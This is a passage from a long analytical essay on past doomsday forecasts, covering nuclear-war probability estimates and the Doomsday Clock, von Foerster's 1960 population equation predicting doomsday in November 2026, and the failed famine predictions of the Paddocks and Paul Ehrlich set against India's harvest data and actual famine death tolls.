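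Some of the people who gave the warnings helped to bring about these changes. Beard and Bronson credit the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists had met since 1957, with laying essential groundwork for the test ban and the non-proliferation treaty. Szilard stayed in Moscow for about a month after attending the 1960 meeting there, because he had found that his Russian colleagues spoke candidly only in private.

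Later treaties cut the arsenals, and the world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1986, though the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Smaller arsenals would make a war less destructive but not necessarily less likely, since a false alarm can start a war as easily with a thousand warheads as with ten thousand. The hotline and the safer warheads more directly affect the chance of war in a given year.

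The evidence does not show that the warnings helped prevent nuclear war. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog lists luck, intermittently skilful diplomacy, informal rules between the superpowers, deterrence and the memory of the Second World War as likely reasons why none occurred. Mueller believes that the memory alone would have been enough. There is no way to test how much difference the hotline made.

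### Later estimates

In 2008 Hellman searched for studies that estimated how often deterrence could be expected to fail, and found none. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes the rough estimate he then made. He considered only wars that might grow out of a crisis over Cuba and broke the path to war into three steps. Events that could start such a crisis had happened about three times in fifty years, or 6 per cent a year. One of the three had led to a major crisis, so he put the chance of that step at 33 per cent. He put the chance that a major crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.2 to 1 per cent a year for this one path.

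The method lets critics see which number to dispute. The last number is the weakest, because the world has had only one Cuban missile crisis and it ended peacefully. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*, Hellman reports a cruder approach, which was to ask people how long deterrence could last before it failed. Almost all thought ten years was too short and a thousand too long, which left a hundred, or roughly 1 per cent a year. This figure reflects people's opinions to the nearest order of magnitude, and the professor of 1969 may have reached his estimate in a similar way.

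Hellman raised his estimate after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing every year. With one bullet in six chambers, that is a rise from about 1.2 per cent a year to about 17 per cent. At the higher rate, the chance of disaster over three years would be 42 per cent. The war went on for at least that long without one, which is weak evidence that the figure was too high.

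Most specialists give lower estimates. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 110 experts on nuclear risk and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, these are annual chances of about 0.25 and 0.05 per cent. Both estimates are for a very large catastrophe, so the chance that somebody uses a single weapon must be higher. The experts' annual figure is about an eighth of the one the professor gave Wald. Fifty-seven years without nuclear war are not enough to tell which is nearer the truth, because that outcome was likely at the experts' rate and still quite possible at the professor's.

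### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known measure of nuclear danger, the Doomsday Clock, does not give a probability. It first appeared in 1947 on the cover of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, with its hands at seven minutes to midnight. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, later said she chose that position because it looked good. In 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, the editor moved the hands to three minutes to midnight, and the magazine has continued to adjust them.

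The setting of the Bulletin's Doomsday Clock has changed with world events. Beard and Bronson report that it stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, and at 17 minutes in 1991, after the Cold War. TIME's *Nearer to Doomsday* reported in 1974 that the editors had moved the clock back to twelve minutes after the 1972 arms agreement but were moving it forward to nine because they were less optimistic. In January 2026 the Bulletin set it at 85 seconds, the closest to midnight it has ever been.

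Nobody can convert these settings into an annual probability of nuclear war, because the Bulletin has never said what chance of war a minute stands for, or over what period. A setting of 85 seconds therefore does not mean that catastrophe is twelve times as likely as it was at 17 minutes. Since 2007 the setting has also taken in climate change and other dangers, which makes it harder to compare with Cold War settings. The clock shows whether a group of informed people think the world has become safer or more dangerous, and they publish it partly to make readers act. It does not follow crises as they happen. The hands stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1963 the editors moved the hands further from midnight.

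## The 1960 equation that set doomsday for November 2026

Most warnings of the period gave a decade or a generation, but *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in Science on 4 November 1960, gave an exact date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that if the population went on growing as before, it would "approach infinity" on that day. The curve stayed fairly close to the true figures until the 1990s. On 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive, and the population was growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

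Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, where he worked with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot in the electrical engineering department. He was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each extra fly lowers the growth rate until the population levels off. Von Foerster and his co-authors suggested that people might be different because they can communicate. If people share inventions and fight disease together, humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then live better and grow faster.

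The simplest version of this idea is that the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the population. If N is the population and c a constant, the growth rate is cN, and the number of people added each year is

dN/dt = cN × N = cN²

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds the consequence in one step by looking at 1/N instead of N:

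d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −c

So 1/N falls by the same amount, c, every year and reaches zero at some date t₀, when N becomes infinite. Before then, the population is N = 1/(c(t₀ − t)), a pattern called hyperbolic growth.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but a population growing hyperbolically doubles each time the remaining period halves. If doomsday is 64 years away, the first doubling takes 32 years, the next 16 and the next eight. The running total of these intervals gets ever closer to 64 years but never passes it, so an infinite number of doublings fits into a finite time. (The 1960 paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining, apparently a slip, because its own equation gives just over half.)

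### Fitting the curve

Von Foerster's team found 24 estimates of the world's population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. Many came from encyclopaedias and almanacs, and the authors dropped any that seemed to have been copied from another source. They then used least squares, the standard method of finding the curve that lies closest to a set of points. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

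where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Its own forecast extended the curve only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. That figure is correct as a measure of time but misleading about the population, which had to rise from under three billion to infinity over that period.

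A close fit also does not show that cooperation caused the growth. Any process that made the growth rate rise with population would have produced the same curve. The medicines and insecticides behind the rapid growth of the 1950s, for example, spread to poor countries regardless of population size. The pattern was also more recent than the paper suggested. Using newer estimates that go back to 10,000 BC, Yakovenko finds that this hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000, and that growth before then was much slower.

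### The formula against the figures

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates. The last two columns give the average annual growth since the row above.

| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations (billions) | Growth in formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
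| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 41% | 0.9% |

For thirty years, the world's population was higher than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a letter in Science called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. The formula's projection overtook the actual population at about that time.

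Writers disagree about when the formula failed because they measure different things. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the departure from hyperbolic growth to the 1960s, when the percentage growth rate stopped rising. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, by which time actual growth was slower than the formula required. World population stayed above the formula's curve until the 1990s only because it had started above it and had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s. The failure could therefore be seen in the growth rate almost twenty years before it appeared in the population total.

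The formula would have failed even if families had stayed as large as they were in 1960. Births minus deaths have rarely added as much as 4 per cent a year to any country's population, but the formula requires the whole world to grow faster than that from about 2002. By 2020 it requires growth of 14 per cent a year, which would mean that women of childbearing age had a baby roughly every twenty months.

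In the formula, nearly all the crowding comes at the end. For the start of 2026 it gives 205 billion people, or about 1,500 per square kilometre of land, which is not much denser than Bangladesh. There is at least one square metre of land per person until about eleven hours before doomsday. United Nations officials had made a similar calculation, assuming that the growth rate of the time would stay constant. Time's *The Numbers Game* quotes their result, which was one square metre per person in 600 years. The officials added that this could never happen because something would prevent it.

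### Why families became smaller

Women had about 5.3 children on average in 1963 and have about 2.2 now, according to the United Nations figures in James (2026), *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*. Four changes contributed most to this decline.

Around 1960 nearly one child in five died before the age of five, and fewer than one in 25 do today. Parents no longer needed to have six children to be confident that some would survive them, as Wald argued in 1979. Schooling also mattered, because girls who stayed at school married later and had a better chance of paid work, and children in class cost their parents money instead of earning it. Families were also leaving farms, where children can help from a young age. About a third of the world's people lived in towns and cities in 1960, and more than half do now.

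Contraception let couples act on these wishes. In poor countries, fewer than one couple in ten used it in the early 1960s, compared with about six in ten by the end of the century. These changes usually arrived together, so demographers still argue about how much each contributed. Adair Turner (2025), in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, finds the same combination over the past half-century in every society that is prosperous and educates its women well.

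Some of the fall was involuntary. China's fertility rate dropped from almost six to under three in the 1970s, while officials pressed couples to marry late and have fewer children. The harsher one-child policy began after most of that drop.

The fertility rate is now close to the replacement level, at which each generation has just enough children to replace itself. That level is about 2.1 children per woman where few children die, and slightly higher for the world as a whole. United Nations demographers expect the global rate to fall below it around 2050, though Yakovenko quotes a 2024 Wall Street Journal article suggesting that this "may have already happened". The population is still growing because many people born when fertility was higher are now having children.

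Present trends may not last either. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) points out that a small group with a slightly higher growth rate can dominate the total population within a few generations. This would require the group's children to want large families as their parents did, and in most such groups so far they have not.

### The demographers reply

In March 1961, Science printed several letters about the paper, including correspondence from Robertson, Bond and colleagues, with a reply from von Foerster's team. The Princeton demographer Ansley Coale joined the argument that June. Von Foerster and his colleagues were still defending themselves in April 1962, in a letter titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

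Much of the dispute was about method. Demographers estimate future births and deaths separately, using the number of people at each age. Von Foerster's team instead fitted one curve to the total population. They believed that demographers had overlooked communication between people as a cause of growth, and that their projections assumed a stability that history did not support.

The two sides agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Harold Dorn's *World Population Growth* (1964), an extract from a January 1962 article in *Science*, cites the doomsday paper. Dorn, of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that people had gained enough control over disease and famine that these no longer governed population growth. Von Foerster had said much the same. Coale and Dorn also sat on the panel that produced the National Academy of Sciences' 1963 report, which treated rapid population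 growth as a serious problem.

The demographers' methods did better over the long run. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, an error of around 2 per cent, while the formula was about 12 per cent too high. The projection could have been right by luck, since nobody in 1958 knew how fast death rates would fall or when birth rates would follow. But unlike the formula, the UN's method could account for changes in family size.

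In "Population" (*Scientific American*, September 1963), the demographer Kingsley Davis calculated that the population would multiply sixfold in a century at the then-current growth rate. He argued from recent history that people acting in their own private interest would reduce that rate. His forecast came true, with the growth rate peaking within a few years.

### Joke or warning?

The predicted day, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen also pointed out that the paper gives the date an error of five and a half years either way. Within that range, from 2021 to 2032, 13 November falls on a Friday only in 2026. The decimals in the paper's result, 2026.87, do correspond to the middle of November, so von Foerster and his co-authors either noticed a coincidence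 or adjusted the last digits to create one.

Time's 1960 article *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* said that von Foerster "does not really believe" people would breed to infinity in 66 years. He was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady at a chosen level. This would mean reducing the average family to "just a little above two children". The suggestions it lists include legislation and heavy taxes on parents with more than two children.

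It is less clear what von Foerster wanted governments to do, since a peoplo-stat could mean free contraception or compulsion. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) searched von Foerster's papers for an answer and found that a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia had written to von Foerster in November 1960, after reading about the article in Time. She already had two teenage daughters, and blamed overpopulation on laws that forced women to bear children they did not want. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with all she said. MacEachern does not treat one polite letter as proof of what the article meant, but it is better evidence than the article itself, which lists taxes and legislation without endorsing or rejecting them.

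The same papers show how much work went into the comedy. An early plan had humanity "choke" to death. In the published version, the readers' distant descendants have plenty to eat but are "squeezed to death". When Science sent the author a letter about the article, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned that the letter was a deadpan joke and had to rewrite his reply in a hurry.

Luis Rocha (2026) goes further in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the 1960 paper with him, says its purpose was to show that projecting a fixed model forward was hopeless, because people adapt and past growth therefore cannot determine future growth. This fits von Foerster's later interests but is hard to find in the paper, which uses the curve's past accuracy as a reason to trust it. Rocha also recalls a simpler aim, to make people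 limit population growth before the planet's finite resources did. The 1960 paper supports that account much better.

The paper forecast doomsday only if the population kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Growth departed from that pattern within a decade, so the forecast was never tested. The paper didn't cause this change. Davis's private interest explains the smaller families, and few of the parents can have heard of von Foerster. The paper's one unconditional claim, made "with considerable confidence", was that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations. That claim has held up well so far.

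### The date arrives

Journalists and scientists returned to the paper in the autumn of 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called the estimate "dead wrong", though he credited von Foerster with seeing that food supplies would mostly keep up. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, noted that the formula was right until the 1990s and that von Foerster and his co-authors had not expected the population to become infinite. Cohen made the most useful criticism, telling Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but less fair to the paper, whose last page asks people to make that choice. Von Foerster and his co-authors expected that lowering birth rates would take an extraordinarily difficult programme of control,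 but most families had fewer children without one.

Some physicists still think the curve contains useful information. *Hominid evolution* (2010) moved the date at which the curve reaches infinity to about 2040 and found good agreement with the data before 2000. Yakovenko's own fit gives 2030. He also reports that two earlier researchers could fit the data to 2030, 2040 or 2050 by changing the exponent slightly. The date was therefore always less certain than a margin of error of five and a half years suggests.

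Yakovenko expects the population to peak in 2030 and then fall, rather than become infinite. His fit gives a maximum of 8.23 billion. He used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations' and put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023. The population is growing by about 70 million a year, so it has probably already passed his maximum, four years before the predicted peak.

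## The forecasts of mass famine

Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people would run out of room before they ran out of food. Two American books, William and Paul Paddock's *Famine—1975!* (1967) and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), predicted that food would run out first, within about ten years. Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed somewhere between one and four million. The forecasts failed mainly because Asia's harvests grew faster than its population, helped by new kinds of wheat and rice that farmers were already planting when the books came out.

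### The Paddocks' triage

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, expected a "population-food collision" that nothing could prevent. Defant (2026), in *A Skeptic’s Guide to Environmental Alarmism*, quotes their prediction that "the calamity will be upon us by 1975". The United States was the only country with much grain to give away, so they thought Americans had to decide who would get it.

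The brothers took their answer from triage in military medicine. When there are more wounded soldiers than doctors can treat, the doctors leave aside those who will die or recover regardless, and treat those whom prompt care can save. Applying this to countries, the Paddocks thought that Libya could get by on its oil money and that Pakistan, or at least its western half, could become self-sufficient with American help. They judged India, Egypt and Haiti to be beyond saving and wanted to stop sending them food.

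In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich wrote that there was "no rational choice" except to adopt some form of this plan. He suggested that West Pakistan might receive aid and East Pakistan might not.

India and Egypt had no mass famine in the 1970s. Egypt's population has more than tripled since the Paddocks wrote, and Egyptians eat a great deal of imported wheat. East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh in 1971, did have a famine in 1974. India imported almost nine million tonnes of grain in 1967, so if the American government had followed the Paddocks' advice at once, it might well have caused the famine they predicted.

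### What Ehrlich forecast

Ehrlich was a butterfly specialist who had joined Stanford University in 1959. His best-known scientific work, a 1964 paper with the botanist Peter Raven, introduced the idea that insects and the plants they eat drive each other's evolution. He wrote *The Population Bomb* with his wife Anne, though only his name was on the cover. The first chapter begins with a taxi ride the family took through a crowded Delhi slum in 1966. The book sold more than two million copies and went through 20 reprints by 1971, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. Ehrlich became the first president of the campaign group Zero Population Growth and appeared more than 20 times on *The Tonight Show*, one of America's most popular television programmes.

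In the prologue to *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich predicted that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes anyone began. He wrote that nothing could now prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". He thought that growing more food could save many lives, but not that it could stop the famines.

He was less certain later in the book. He wrote that the misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two decades if the optimists were right, but that massive famines would begin "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were. He believed that most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and that people should plan as if they were right. That is a sensible way to prepare for a danger, but in the prologue he had presented the assumption as a fact.

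The book also contains three scenarios for the following fifteen years, which Ehrlich described as "just possibilities, not predictions". In one, a war in Thailand ends with nuclear fallout killing more than 100 million Americans. In another, smog kills 90,000 people in Los Angeles, and a later nuclear war leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. Kohn and Weir may have borrowed the figure of 90,000 for their 1969 timetable.

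Ehrlich meant the remaining scenario to be cheerful. In it, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, perhaps half a billion people starve, and the rich countries then organise a recovery. He called half a billion a fifth of the world's population, but it was about a seventh. He challenged readers to write a more optimistic scenario. Those fifteen years turned out much better than the one he wrote.

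Ehrlich said that the scenarios were not predictions, but he wrote that they "describe the kinds of disasters that will occur", which is a vague forecast.

A revised edition in 1971 changed the dates of the famines in the prologue to "the 1970s and 1980s", which gave the forecast another ten years, but it did not come true by the later date either. There is also a minor difference in wording between sources. *The bomb that fizzled* (Wein, 2026) quotes the prologue as saying that people "will starve to death", while the February 1970 printing has "are going to starve to death".

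The 1971 edition also dropped a statement that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. Ehrlich was quoting Raymond Ewell, a fertiliser specialist who thought India might manage it by 1990, though lists of failed predictions often attribute the statement to Ehrlich himself. Ehrlich agreed with Ewell and added that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who expected India to be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever".

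Other quotations have lost their context. The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* treats lifeless oceans by 1979 and an American population of 23 million by 1999 as predictions, but they come from "Eco-Catastrophe!", a 1969 magazine story that Ehrlich set in the future. Kovarik (2026) writes in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* that he contended England "will not exist in the year 2000". The journalist Clyde Haberman, in a 2015 article for Retro Report, more carefully reports that Ehrlich said only that the odds of this were fair.

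Ehrlich's critics can cite his actual forecasts without relying on the scenarios. Two that he made in 1970 did not come true. According to the Washington Examiner, he said that at least 100 to 200 million people a year would be starving to death within ten years. At the time, a little over 40 million people a year were dying from all causes. He also warned that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity.

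### The argument behind the forecast

Food per person grows at roughly the harvest's growth rate minus the population's. If the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year and the harvest by 2 per cent, each person has about 0.5 per cent less food every year. Ehrlich argued that the population was already growing faster than the harvest in most poor countries, and that nobody could speed up the growth of their harvests in time. The table sets out the steps of his argument.

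| Step in the argument | Ehrlich's evidence | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Populations in poor countries double every 20 to 35 years | Growth figures for 1968, which gave 20 years for the Philippines and 31 for Indonesia | Right for the 1970s |
| Food per head is already falling | Population overtook food production in about 1958, and each person had 2 per cent less to eat in 1966 | Wrong as a trend; bad weather caused much of the fall in 1965 and 1966 |
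| There is no spare land | Soviet grain farming had failed on the dry plains of Kazakhstan, and cleared soil in the Amazon turned to rock | Mostly right, though Brazilians later farmed their savanna by adding lime to the soil |
| Rich countries cannot make up the shortage | American surpluses were gone, and American farms were already highly efficient | Wrong; American grain exports more than doubled in the 1970s |
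| Technology will come too late | Farming the sea, desalination and food grown on petroleum were all years away | Right about these, but wrong about wheat and rice |

If land was scarce and populations were doubling, farmers had to grow much more on each field. Ehrlich's forecast depended on his belief that they could not do so within a decade. But they did, and since 1961 the world's grain harvest has more than tripled while cropland has expanded by only about 15 per cent.

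Falling fertility does little to explain why the forecast for the 1970s was wrong. Most of the people who would need food in that decade were already alive when the forecast was made, and the population of poor countries kept growing by more than 2 per cent a year.

Ehrlich also assumed that a shortage of food per head leads directly to famine. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen showed that people starve when they can no longer grow, buy or otherwise obtain food, which can happen even in a year when the country has plenty. A government can also prevent deaths in a bad year by giving people wages or rations.

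### Short wheat and short rice

Nitrogen fertiliser makes old varieties of wheat grow taller and produce heavier heads of grain. With too much fertiliser, the long stems fall over and much of the crop rots on the ground. This limited how much fertiliser a farmer could usefully apply.

Plant breeders kept heavily fertilised wheat from falling over by shortening its stem. A Japanese wheat called Norin 10 was short because its genes made it respond weakly to its own growth hormone. In the 1950s Norman Borlaug, an American working in Mexico, crossed descendants of Norin 10 with local wheats that resisted rust, a fungal disease. The new plants stayed upright and put more of their growth into grain and less into straw.

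Borlaug also grew two generations of wheat a year, at sites hundreds of miles apart. Only plants that tolerated different day lengths did well at both, so the varieties he selected could grow in India and Pakistan as well as in Mexico. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines used a dwarf variety from Taiwan to make similar changes to rice. Their first major success, IR8, also ripened weeks earlier than traditional varieties, so many farmers could harvest two crops a year. The new wheat and rice needed fertiliser and reliable water, so they did best on irrigated land.

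The work began long before the famine forecasts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1944 | Borlaug joins the wheat programme in Mexico |
| 1962 | Mexican farmers receive the first short-stemmed varieties |
| 1966 | India imports 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed wheat, and the rice institute releases IR8 |
| 1967 | The Paddocks publish *Famine—1975!* |
| March 1968 | William Gaud, head of the American aid agency, calls the change a "green revolution" |
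| Spring 1968 | India and Pakistan harvest record wheat crops |
| May 1968 | Ehrlich publishes *The Population Bomb* |

*Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater 2026), from the group formerly called Zero Population Growth, blames the book's mistakes about farming on an "unforeseeable" rise in yields. The book contradicts this, because Ehrlich devoted several pages to the new crop varieties. He wrote that they could at least double yields under proper conditions and were the best hope of reducing the coming famines. He cited an estimate by Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, that farmers had planted 16 million acres with them in the 1967–68 crop year and that this area might double the following year.

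Ehrlich gave reasons for not relying on the new seed varieties. Only farmers with irrigation and credit could use them properly, and nobody knew how they would stand up to pests over many years. William Paddock worried that a change in the weather might favour some unknown disease. These were serious objections in 1968, and they made it reasonable to think famine was still possible, but they did not justify Ehrlich's statement that it was certain.

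### India's harvests

India is the best test of the forecasts, because the Paddocks and Ehrlich both thought its situation was probably hopeless. The figures below are in millions of tonnes and come from India's revised official statistics, which count peas, beans and lentils as grain.

| Crop year | Wheat | All grain |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | 12 | 89 |
| 1965–66 | 10 | 72 |
| 1967–68 | 17 | 95 |
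| 1970–71 | 24 | 108 |
| 1975–76 | 29 | 121 |
| 1978–79 | 36 | 132 |
| 2024–25 | 118 | 358 |

The 1968 wheat crop was so large that officials in some places stored grain in schools. Ehrlich had quoted another expert, Louis Bean, who called the grain harvest of about 95 million tons a maximum. Bean gave two-to-one odds that production would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. The next three harvests were 94, 99 and 108 million tonnes.

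India's government hoped to be self-sufficient in grain by 1971, which Ehrlich called a fantasy. In 1972 India exported slightly more grain than it imported. Drought and high oil prices then forced it to buy millions of tonnes abroad from 1973 to 1975, but it has needed few imports in most years since. India therefore reached self-sufficiency about one year later than the government had hoped, or about five years later if only lasting self-sufficiency counts.

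Between the good years of 1964–65 and 1978–79, India's grain production rose by almost half and its population by more than a third, so grain per head increased by only about 8 per cent. Nearly all the improvement was in wheat and rice, and production of lentils and beans hardly changed. India was also self-sufficient only in the sense that its farmers grew as much as Indians could afford to buy, and many could not afford enough.

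Drought returned to India in the decade of the forecast, and in 1972 and 1973 the harvest failed across much of the western state of Maharashtra. At the worst point, nearly five million people worked for wages on government relief projects. Estimates of the extra deaths go as high as about 130,000, but there was no mass starvation.

### The famines that did happen

Famine deaths are hard to count accurately because the governments responsible often hide them and most victims die of infections rather than directly of starvation. The table gives rough ranges from published estimates.

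| Decade | Deaths | Largest famines |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 10 to 30 million | China, Biafra |
| 1970s | 1 to 4 million | Cambodia, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, the Sahel |
| 1980s | About 1 million | Ethiopia, Sudan, Mozambique |
| 1990s | 0.5 to 4 million | North Korea, Somalia, Sudan |
| 2000s | Probably under 1 million | Congo, where researchers dispute how many war deaths to count |
| 2010s | About 0.5 million | Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen |

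China accounts for nearly all the famine deaths in the 1960s. Its famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 15 and 45 million people, after Mao Zedong's government forced farmers into communes and took grain based on invented harvest figures. The famine ended before either famine book was published, and outsiders knew little about its scale until the 1980s. Famine deaths therefore fell after the 1960s more because Mao's Great Leap Forward had ended than because of new seeds.

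If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, the death toll Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s was at least fifty times too high. The famines of that decade also had causes other than the one he described.

Rain failed repeatedly from 1968 to 1974 in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Herders lost most of their animals, and perhaps 100,000 people died. This famine comes closer to Ehrlich's account than any other of the decade, because growing numbers of people and cattle were living on land that could not support them through a long drought.

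Drought also struck the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1972 and 1973, but the country's total food production fell only slightly. Sen found that food was leaving Wollo while people there starved, because they had no money to buy it. Emperor Haile Selassie's government concealed the famine, which killed between 40,000 and 200,000 people, and the scandal contributed to his overthrow in 1974.

During the 1974 famine, Bangladesh had more food per head than in the years on either side, according to Sen. Floods that summer left farm labourers without work, and traders who expected a poor harvest held back rice, which doubled in price. The United States had delayed food shipments because Bangladesh was selling jute sacks to Cuba. The government admitted to 26,000 deaths, while independent estimates reach 1.5 million.

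In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities in 1975, forced people to work on collective farms and took the rice they grew. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died in under four years, perhaps half of them from hunger and disease.

Armies and governments have also caused recent famines, including in 2025, when farmers worldwide harvested a record grain crop. A United Nations-backed system called the IPC declares a famine when at least a fifth of households have almost no food, at least 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished and at least two people in every 10,000 die of hunger each day. In August 2024 its experts confirmed famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in the Sudanese region of Darfur, during a civil war in which both sides had blocked aid. They confirmed famine in Gaza in August 2025, after Israel had severely restricted food deliveries for months, and found that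 it had ended by December, following a ceasefire. In November 2025 they confirmed famine in the Sudanese cities of El Fasher and Kadugli, and in February 2026 they warned that malnutrition in two more districts of Darfur had passed the famine threshold.

### Hunger without famine

Chronic hunger has declined too, though less than some of Ehrlich's critics suggest. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* reports that the daily calories available per person have risen by more than a third, from about 2,200 in 1961 to almost 3,000. That figure includes food people throw away, and the average hides large differences.

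Reason also writes that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37 per cent in 1969–71 to 8.2 per cent in 2024, but the second figure is for the whole world. The 2024 share in developing countries alone was nearer 10 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

The number of hungry people has fallen much less than the percentage, because the population has grown. The earlier figure corresponds to more than 900 million people, and the United Nations estimated 673 million for 2024. Statisticians have changed their methods since 1970, so the comparison is approximate. The percentage was lower before the pandemic than in 2024, and it is rising in much of Africa.

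### The Ehrlichs' defence

In their 2009 essay "The Population Bomb Revisited", Paul and Anne Ehrlich called the scenarios their biggest tactical mistake, because critics treated them as predictions even though the book said they were not. They admitted that the scenarios were far off, especially in their timing, but argued that famine, plague and nuclear war were dangers that people in 1968 needed to think about. Kovarik reports that Ehrlich also said the book had been "way too optimistic", given climate change and toxic pollution.

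The Ehrlichs were right about the scenarios, but their argument does not apply to the prologue, where Ehrlich stated outright that the famines would happen. Climate change may badly damage harvests in the future, but that would not make a forecast about the 1970s correct. It is a new danger with a different cause and needs a separate forecast.

The timing counts against the argument supporters sometimes make that the book helped to prevent the disaster. Nater reports Ehrlich's own claim that he had issued the warnings to prevent horrific outcomes. To prevent famine, the warnings would have had to lead people to grow more food, but the breeders had done most of their work by 1966, and India harvested its record wheat crop in the months around publication. Ehrlich had also written that the deaths would come in spite of any crash programme. Dorling (2026) acknowledges in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*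 that the book increased support for contraception and abortion, but smaller families could not have done much to feed people within ten years.

A stronger defence of the forecast counts deaths from disease as starvation if hunger contributed to them. Ehrlich pointed out in 1968 that hungry people often die of diseases they would otherwise survive. About 16 million children under five were dying each year around 1970, and later research links nearly half of such deaths to undernutrition. If the same share applied then, hunger contributed to perhaps 70 or 80 million deaths of young children in the 1970s, which is much closer to the forecast than the famine figures are.

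Ehrlich predicted that deaths would increase. He put the number of people starving in 1968 at 3.5 million or more, and called it "a mere handful" compared with the number he expected a decade later. Child deaths and the world's overall death rate both fell during the 1970s. Reason gives the overall rate as 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 and 8 in 2023.

Ehrlich prepared another defence in the book's last chapter, "What if I'm Wrong?", where he compared his position to the French philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that believing in God was a safe bet. If Ehrlich was right, following his advice would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be "better fed, better housed, and happier". This might be true of voluntary contraception and better farming, but he also proposed cutting off food aid to countries he thought hopeless and helping India to sterilise men by force, which would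 have caused needless suffering if he was wrong.

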